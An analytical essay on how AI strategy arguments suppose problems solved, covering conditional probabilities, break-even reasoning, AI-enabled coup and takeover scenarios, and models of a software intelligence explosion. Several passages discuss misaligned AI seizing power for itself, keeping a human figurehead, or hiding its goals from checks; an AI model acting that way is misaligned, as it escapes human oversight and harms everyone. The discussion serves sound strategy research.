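# What AI Strategy Arguments Leave Out When They Suppose a Problem Solved

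## How "suppose it is solved" works in an argument

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should act as AI systems approach and perhaps surpass human abilities. Much of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet, so people who study it have to reason from suppositions. They often suppose that a hard problem is solved, for example that engineers can make AI do what they intend, or that any government that cheats on a treaty will be caught. Such a supposition is a stipulation, something a writer takes as given, openly or silently, in order to study something else. The resulting conclusion is conditional, meaning that the argument supports it only for the case in which the stipulation holds.

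Four terms recur in these stipulations. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to have, though writers may differ in what they mean by calling it "solved". Compute means the chips and processing that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree widely about how long it would last. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying. In July 2026, for example, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" of AI development. Verification matters here because neither government is likely to slow down on the other's word alone.

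### Why analysts stipulate

One reason to suppose a problem solved is division of labor. A specialist in constitutional law who cannot solve alignment can still suppose it solved and study how AI might affect the balance of powers, without believing that anyone will solve it. Dickens (2026), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, supposes alignment solved to examine neglected problems that would remain, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass unemployment. Yet Dickens also thinks that AI companies will almost certainly fail to solve alignment.

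Analysts also suppose a problem solved to keep their analysis tractable. A forecast that lets every quantity vary can't predict anything, so they fix some quantities and study the rest.

Supposing a problem solved can also isolate one cause. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare two short stories in which humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In one, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in the other it seizes power for the small group that controls it. The latter story shows that a danger remains without misalignment. *Alignment is not all you need* supposes away malfunctions, then common misuse, then the alignment problem, then ("magically") the difficulty of global coordination, and arrives at the question of who holds power.

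### Three forms of stipulation

In the most straightforward form, declared scope, the author states the assumption and limits the conclusion to cases where it holds. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a plan by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI progress, as a "wish list" and not as a prediction. The plan starts from a country "blessed with some extra foresight and determination". Saying that the real country may lack these qualities is no objection, because the plan openly assumes them. A reader can still ask how much of the advice would apply without them.

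A silent default is an assumption that nobody states, often because nobody noticed making it. *AI-enabled coups*, which presents a report by Davidson and his co-authors, argues that work against such coups would have a strong case even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that creates much of the danger, so preventing the human takeover could lead to an AI takeover. Someone replied that the original sentence "implicitly assumes" that such work doesn't change the probability of AI takeover, but defended the assumption as roughly right. That defense may well succeed, but nobody had a reason to offer it until someone noticed the assumption.

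In the remaining form, the author states a condition but leaves it out of the headline. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) gives the team's guesses of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, which range from 2% to 20%, conditional on avoiding an AI takeover. The scenario that follows also supposes that researchers solve alignment in time, which the team says "might very well be false". Both assumptions appear near the top of the piece but not in the title. Anyone who hears only "2% to 20%" hears a larger claim than the team made. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were 60%, the same guesses would come to between 1.2% and 12% overall.

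### From a conditional conclusion to a probability

That last conversion was easy because a human can hardly be dictator of a world that an AI controls, so the excluded cases add nothing. Usually they add something, and the argument gives no hint how much. Write S for the stipulation and C for the conclusion. The probability of C is then

P(C) = P(C|S) P(S) + P(C|not S) P(not S),

where P(C|S) means the probability of C given that S holds. An argument that supposes S can tell its reader about the first factor, P(C|S). It contains no information about P(C|not S), because it set those cases aside at the start.

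Suppose the argument makes C 90% likely given S, and S is 60% likely. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second is 0.4 times the probability of C if S is false, which is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 1. So P(C) lies between 0.54 and 0.94. The range is 0.4 wide because that is the probability that S is false, so better reasoning about the case where S holds won't narrow it. If S were 90% likely, the range would run from 0.81 to 0.91, and the conditional conclusion would be nearly as good as an unconditional one.

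But informed people disagree about P(S), and some change their minds by large amounts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies for keeping AI under human control seemed good enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, once put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 40–50% and now puts it at 5–8%, a figure that does not depend on new advances in alignment. The article's title contradicts such optimism. An extinction estimate is not P(S), but a revision that large suggests that arguments should not rely heavily on any single figure for P(S).

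Most arguments rest on more than one assumption. The scenario of the power-seeking chief executive has four:

- researchers solve alignment in time;
- it nevertheless remains hard to check what goals an AI has, so that nobody catches the plot;
- one company and one country hold a commanding lead;
- the chief executive wants to take over.

As an illustration, if each of the four assumptions has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, all four hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If they are not independent, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the assumptions always fail together, and 0.2 if no two ever do, because the four separate 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

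Where a real case falls in that range depends on how the assumptions affect one another, which can raise or lower the joint probability. The AI Futures Project team points out that the first two items on its list are in tension, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how developers make sure it has the intended ones. That tension lowers the joint probability below the independent figure. Perhaps more often, the assumptions make one another more likely, and the joint probability is higher. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, warned against multiplying a row of middling probabilities to make an event look unlikely. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination,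 gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that forecasters have to judge each later stage as if the earlier ones had already happened, and if they had, the forecaster would usually have been wrong about something. Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. Several commenters replied that these problems don't make it a fallacy to break an event into stages, and one passed on a report that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did it all the time. They are right about the mathematics, because the product rule is correct as long as each factor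 is conditional on the ones before it. With conditional probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, four assumptions hold jointly 65% of the time, compared with the 41% that careless multiplication gave.

### The break-even probability

A planner often does not need to know P(S) exactly, only whether it is high enough. Suppose that a plan does better than the alternative by an amount G when S holds and worse by an amount L when S fails. If p is the probability of S, the plan's expected advantage is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

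p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, below which the recommended action is worse than its alternative. A plan that gains 10 when S holds and loses 40 when it fails needs S to be at least 80% likely, since 40/50 = 0.8. At 60%, the plan loses 10 on average. If S consists of four assumptions, each 80% likely, the plan breaks even only if the four are certain to be all true or all false.

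The formula also shows what a precaution is worth. Suppose a fallback reduces the loss from 40 to 10 but lowers the payoff by 1 in every case. The plan now gains 9 or loses 11, and the break-even probability falls from 80% to 55%. If one person thinks alignment is 60% likely to be solved and another thinks 75%, both would reject the original plan and accept the amended one without having to settle their disagreement.

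In the exchange about coups, one commenter took "a tenth as bad" to mean that a human takeover loses 10% of the value of the future while an AI takeover loses nearly all of it. Preventing a human takeover then gains 0.1 if no AI takeover follows and loses 0.9 if one does. The break-even probability of no AI takeover is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9), or 90%, so anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human takeover. That conclusion is at odds with a report on preventing coups. However, the commenter made it conditional on the two risks being uncorrelated, which is the weakest part of the calculation.

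### Learning that a problem is solved, and inserting the solution

"Suppose alignment is solved" can mean two things. We can suppose we learn that people actually solved it, or we can take the world as we expect it to be and insert a solution, leaving everything else as it was. The two usually give different answers, because learning that people solved alignment would also be evidence about what kind of world we live in.

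Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. Half are careful, with competent companies and attentive governments, and half are careless. People solve alignment in 60% of the careful worlds and in 20% of the careless ones. The risk of a coup is 5% in a careful world and 30% in a careless one. For simplicity, assume that within each kind of world, this risk is the same whether or not alignment is solved.

| | Careful | Careless | Total |
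|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Worlds that solve alignment | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Coups among the worlds that solve it | 15 | 30 | 45 of 400 (11.25%) |
| Coups if every world simply receives a solution | 25 | 150 | 175 of 1,000 (17.5%) |

If we learn that alignment was solved, we should lower our estimate of the risk of a coup to 11.25%, because three quarters of the worlds that solve it are careful ones. If we instead add a solution to every world, only half the worlds are careful, as before, and the risk stays at 17.5%. Both figures are correct. The lower one is the risk to expect if the research succeeds, while the higher one is the risk if a solution arrived without the institutions that would normally have produced it. An author who supposes alignment solved and then describes a government as negligent as today's is describing the second case, but readers may take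 it as a forecast of what will happen if the research succeeds.

How alignment is solved changes the risk that remains, as the AI Futures Project team noticed in its own scenario. In a note, the team writes that if alignment is so difficult that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, a takeover by a chief executive becomes less likely, because the slowdown would probably bring officials into the company to watch its leaders.

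Learning also undoes part of the calculation about coups. A participant in the thread argued that a person who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI to seize power, and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, since most of them oppose the plan. A misaligned AI could easily keep the power for itself. If it hands the power back, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup. To use invented numbers, if AI takeover is 30% likely across all worlds, a human takeover that loses 10% of the future looks worthwhile. If AI takeover is only 5% likely in the worlds where coups succeed, the same human takeover makes things worse. Another participant doubted that the evidence is so strong, because a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead in place while that was useful. This doubt seems fair, but it affects the size of the correction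 more than its direction.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

A long argument makes more assumptions than a reader can check. Military planning has a useful vocabulary for choosing among them. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, developed a five-step planning method for the US Army as the Cold War was ending, when plans built on a single expected future had begun to look unsafe. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) called an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organization's operations or plans. They called it "vulnerable" if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning time horizon, the furthest date that the planners consider. The definition needs a time horizon because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough period.

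"Important" proved to be an awkward word, so Dewar replaced it with "load-bearing" in his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. An example from the 1993 report shows why a new term might help. Army planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. This assumption mattered a great deal to the Army, which spent heavily on preparing for it, but it was not load-bearing, because the Army's plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone in some instance. The planners also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and this assumption was load-bearing, because the whole concept would be in trouble if it were wrong.

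In an argument, as opposed to a plan, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would substantially change the conclusion. In the notation used above, P(C|S) and P(C|not S) are far apart. An assumption is vulnerable if it could plausibly fail within the period the argument covers, so that P(not S) is too large to ignore. An assumption can have one property without the other. The AI Futures Project team took the dates and takeoff speed for its scenario about the chief executive from *AI 2027*, its earlier forecast, but says that the core dynamics should carry over to other timelines. If so, the dates are vulnerable but not load-bearing. The assumption that a single company has a commanding lead is both. The team says that when several developers stay close together, it becomes harder for one group to act against government and civil society.

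Readers should pay most attention to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and these are often unstated. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions beneath one Army concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They printed a sample and judged only the implicit ones in it arguably important. Planners fail to recognize some implicit assumptions and knowingly suppress others, as when an Army document takes for granted that there will still be a separate Army in 15 years. Dewar's book adds another kind, which starts out explicit. An organization writes an assumption down, succeeds with the plan, and forgets the assumption, which becomes part of standard procedure until nobody can challenge it because everyone accepts it. People forget conditions left out of a headline in the same way, but faster.

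### Comfortable improbabilities and "playing to your outs"

Some people argue that one should sometimes act on an assumption that is probably false. Yudkowsky attacked this argument in April 2022, in a post that struck many readers as an announcement of defeat. He thought that humanity would very probably not survive superintelligence, and he advised people to work on raising the log odds of survival and to call this "dying with dignity". On a log odds scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as going from 33% to 50%.

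The argument being criticized assumes that if S is false, everyone dies whatever anyone does. Every plan is then worth zero if S is false, so its expected value is P(S) multiplied by its value if S is true. Because P(S) is the same for every plan, the best plan is the one that works best if S is true, however improbable S is. In the break-even formula, L is zero, so the threshold is also zero.

Yudkowsky's most practical answer is that L is not zero. Desperate schemes tend to do harm, and they draw people away from work that would position humanity to benefit if the situation turned out unexpectedly better. Even a small L can change which option is better. Suppose S is 5% likely, and a scheme gives a 50% chance of survival if S is true and none otherwise. Overall, the scheme gives a 2.5% chance of survival. Ordinary careful work that gives a 3% chance whether or not S is true is better, but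 it looks hopeless to someone who has already assumed S and is comparing 3% with 50%.

Yudkowsky also objected that people do not stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they reason that they are doomed anyway if it is true, so they suppose it is false. If they make three independent suppositions, each with a 20% chance of being right, they are planning for a world with a probability below 1%. He would allow a person at most one such bet in a lifetime, and remarked that people who reason this way rarely keep count. He also claimed that a plan that seems 40% likely to work in such an unfamiliar field in reality has no chance. That claim is much harder to assess, because it rests on comparisons with rocketry and computer security.

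Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted most of this but disliked the slogan. Ladish's alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely, and does better to ask which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as though one of them will come. Ladish saw the risk that this would encourage the habit Yudkowsky had condemned, and distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably will not.

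The formula for P(C) shows why this distinction matters. If survival requires S, P(survival|not S) is close to zero, and a person who works as though S will hold gives up very little. If only the person's plan requires S, other routes to survival remain, and the plan may damage them. Commenters doubted that anyone can tell the two cases apart. They pointed out that a card player can list the remaining cards, but nobody knows all the outs in reality, so a person who plays to the few that come to mind may wreck others without noticing. One expected that a hundred people doing this without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. Ladish answered that too few people were trying to make good plans at all, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A critic replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a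 few people who misread the advice could outweigh the many who follow it sensibly.

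## The software intelligence explosion: supposing compute is not a limit

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI software, without a matching growth in hardware. Whether one is possible affects how much warning the world would get. Chip factories and data centers take years to build, so governments would have some time to react to an acceleration that depended on new ones, but they might have only months if it ran on existing chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) charts a model in which AI takes over software research at month zero. In the explosive cases, progress turns sharply upward within five to eight months, and in the others it peters out.

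The argument starts with a company that builds an AI able to do the work of its human researchers. The company runs many copies on the chips it already owns, and the copies discover better algorithms. Better algorithms need less compute for the same work, so the same chips can run more copies. The additional copies help discover further improvements, and the loop repeats.

People who make this argument say openly that they hold hardware fixed, so that any acceleration in progress must come from software. But the argument also depends on a less obvious assumption, that the fixed hardware does not hold research back as the number of researchers grows. AI researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips for their experiments, they may not get a thousand times as much done.

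### The growth condition

Even if compute is no limit, two things work against the loop. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have made the easy discoveries. Parallel work also overlaps, so a thousand people working at once duplicate some of one another's efforts. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both into a standard equation from the economics of growth:

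dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ equals 1 if no work is duplicated and is smaller otherwise.

Suppose for now that research effort is the number of AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, that number is proportional to software quality, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1 and slows down if it is below. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 7%. Each doubling then takes a little less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first, though in reality something must stop the process. With φ = 0.3, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%, and there is no explosion.

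In 2025, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, used a single number that combines the two parameters, r = λ/(1 − φ). It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The explosive example has an r of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and the other has an r of 0.86. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

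### A thousand times the labor on the same chips

To let compute matter, we need a rule for how labor and compute combine into research effort. Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can replace another:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is research labor, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and AI multiplies research labor while compute stays fixed.

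| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor | Research effort with 1,000,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first thousandfold increase roughly doubles research effort and the second adds almost nothing. The formula in that row reduces to F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which can't exceed 2 however large L becomes, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would only double a company's research effort.

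Whitfill and Wu derive how the growth condition depends on σ. If σ is above 1, labor can stand in for compute and the condition is the familiar φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans would then be enough to cause an explosion. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that σ is above 1.

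Whether labor can replace compute is also hard to settle by reflection. Researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully and design smaller ones, which suggests that it can. But they eventually have to test whether an idea works, however carefully they have thought about it.

### What the spending of four companies shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. A firm that minimizes its costs will shift toward compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ can be estimated from the size of that shift. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in relative wages leads the firm to use about 2% more compute per researcher.

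The data are thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no historical series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year.

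With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 in a Monte Carlo simulation). At that elasticity, 1,000 times the labor in the example above would produce about 330 times the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced their measure of compute with research compute divided by training compute. This ratio represents the number of near-frontier experiments, which researchers might need because an experiment may have to grow with frontier models to remain informative about them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 in the simulation). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

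Both results come from the same trend, a decade-long fall in wages as a share of the firms' spending. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but firms bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens when buyers can replace one input with another. The price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages because the experiments were growing. Labor became cheaper relative to experiments, yet its share of spending still fell, which suggests that firms needed the experiments even at higher prices.

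Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two specifications. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it clearly did, which counts against the raw-compute estimate of 2.58. The other estimate, however, depends more heavily on the assumed ratio of one third, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. Its regression also has training compute on both sides, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is weaker evidence than it looks.

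Most of their robustness checks reproduce the split, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but this one deserves more attention because 0.893 is on the other side of the threshold of 1. An elasticity of 0.893 would rule out an explosion in the strict sense of growth that keeps accelerating. Yet in the example with equal weights, 1,000 times the labor would still produce about 16 times the research effort, and the ceiling would be about 325 times, however much labor was added. Even after a deduction for duplicated work, that could be a very large acceleration. A σ below 1 is therefore not enough to conclude that progress would stay slow, unless it is well below 1.

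### Efficiency and capability

Another difficulty with r is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organization GovAI, points out that in such a model enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Many copies of a mediocre AI could likewise replace a good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

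Each has its own elasticity. When the technology level A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. Writing β for 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, an explosion requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The σ in this condition is the elasticity between different research tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be below 1. Rapid progress in either efficiency or capability can't make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to humans hold back research. If only capability improves, a fixed population of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks.

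Tadepalli then estimated both returns. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human, and the length that a model completes half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to software and combined it with data on how long research tasks take, giving a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

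Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. Published estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year (0.09 to 1.17 in natural logarithms). An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

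Compute is still mostly missing from this model, which includes only the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli says that the model does not describe how shortages of training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion, and that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". That states the scope clearly, but people tend to repeat numbers like 49% without mentioning the scope. The task elasticity of 0.61 comes from GATE, an economy-wide model of automation, because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

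The paper's appendix allows a rough check on how much omitting experimental compute matters. If we count it as an input to past research, the logarithm of inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, compared with 0.86 for staff alone. The efficiency return then falls from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold of 1 that applies if compute is no limit. This corrects only the inputs to past research and doesn't account for experimental compute ceasing to grow during an explosion. Tadepalli also lists other researchers' point estimates of r, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Several exceed 1, but none exceeds 2, the threshold at an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, although one published range extends to 4.

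### Can researchers get by with smaller experiments?

People who expect an explosion reply that researchers rarely need frontier-scale experiments, because they can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes this argument to Davidson, along with the observation that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are at the frontier.

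If researchers can extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, this one-time gain leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. The bottleneck loosens only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, so that useful experiments keep shrinking relative to frontier models. Better algorithms alone are not enough, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier model by the same proportion. Continual improvement in extrapolation seems possible, but there must be some size below which researchers can learn nothing about a large model from a small one.

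Josephson's own evidence suggests that this size is sometimes large. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago separated algorithmic advances that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested several on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with about 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at every scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but by little at small scale. Josephson guesses that advances that help only with a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. This figure is a rough estimate, because the classification rests largely on the published literature and on tests of one small model, and it leaves out the training that follows pretraining.

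Josephson also replies to Davidson that the "small" experiments at leading companies run on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago. This explains why progress has continued without constant frontier runs. But the point seems to help Davidson's case nearly as much as it hurts it, since a company would keep all those chips during an explosion and lose only the growth in their number.

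Advances that need scale also make the estimates of r less reliable, as Davidson concedes. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 operations and better algorithms in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain appeared only because the company used more compute. If it ran the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones might need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them. That 2.5-fold gain is the relevant one when hardware is fixed.

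Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute does not grow much in between. The numbers in the example are invented, so they can't show whether that is right. But they lower the growth rate by about 24% in logarithms, and a reduction of about 6% would bring Tadepalli's central estimate below the threshold. The correction does not carry over exactly, because Tadepalli's figure draws partly on other methods of measurement. Still, if r is really that close to 1, a correction that Davidson could fairly call small might bring it below the threshold.

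Another reply is that AI researchers would choose their experiments better. If nine out of ten experiments today teach researchers nothing, choosing perfectly would make the same compute ten times as productive. But that gain happens once. For an explosion to continue, the remaining experiments would have to become more and more informative. Tadepalli's model counts superhuman judgment about research directions only as an efficiency gain, while the AI Futures Project's model gives it a much larger role.

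Finally, those who expect an explosion can object that four companies are too few to extrapolate from. I think this is right, and that sample size isn't the only problem. Compute per employee rose steeply in these companies, whereas an explosion would reduce it by a factor of a thousand or more, and no company has operated under such conditions. But the objection applies equally to the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10, so it leaves the elasticity unknown and gives no reason to assume that it is high.

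### Reports from inside Anthropic

Evidence from inside the companies has begun to appear. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan can see figures that outsiders have had to guess. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) adds in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

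This seems to support the software argument, since better algorithms evidently achieved a lot without enormous training runs. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a modest training run may follow a very large number of experiments. If research compute grew while training runs stayed modest, then Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third is wrong for recent years, and companies have been able to run more and more experiments for each frontier model. Some of the algorithmic progress Kaplan describes would then come from growing compute, and would slow if the compute stopped growing.

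A dispute over how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research also depends on the role of compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can't fully check the figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%.

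That calculation uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of 1 (Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on the exact equation). In this model, with chips fixed, 1,000 times the labor would make progress about 45 times as fast, before ideas get harder to find. A sustained explosion would need r to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Of the point estimates above, only the one for language models is that high, by a small margin.

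### An experiment that would settle the elasticity

Historical data can't easily separate the effects of labor and compute, because companies increased both at once. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials for this reason. An AI company could run one by giving comparable research teams different budgets at random. Some teams would get ten times as many AI agents with the same compute for experiments, and others would keep their agents but get a tenth of the compute. With equal weights, and before any penalty for duplicated work, the production function predicts the following research effort, relative to a team with the normal budget:

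| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the labor, same compute | Same labor, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The trial needs both treatments because the true weights are unknown. If extra labor helps very little, the elasticity may be low, or labor may have a small weight. The effect of cutting compute helps to tell these apart. A further group with ten times both inputs would reveal the duplication penalty, since its output should rise by a factor of 10^λ. The company would also have to judge the teams' discoveries on a large model. If it judged them on small ones, it would be assuming that small experiments extrapolate, which the trial is partly meant to test.

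Such a trial would be expensive. It would probably underestimate the long-run elasticity, because a few months might be too short for teams to learn to work with little compute. It would also cover only a tenfold change, and the elasticity may not stay constant over the thousandfold change that the argument concerns. Companies could run the trial at several ratios of labor to compute and see whether the estimate falls as compute becomes scarcer.

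Better data would help in the meantime. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Davidson wants companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would improve estimates of r. But an r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if σ is also above 1.

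## The AI Futures Project's forecasts: supposing no one slows down

The AI Futures Project tries to forecast when AI could take over AI research and, separately, when AI software could keep improving itself on existing chips. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the team uses them to argue that developers should slow down.

The best known of these forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding and then research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, their mode, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,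 had moved his median to 2028 before publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that the story kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

### Extending a trend line

The dates depended on a separate model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

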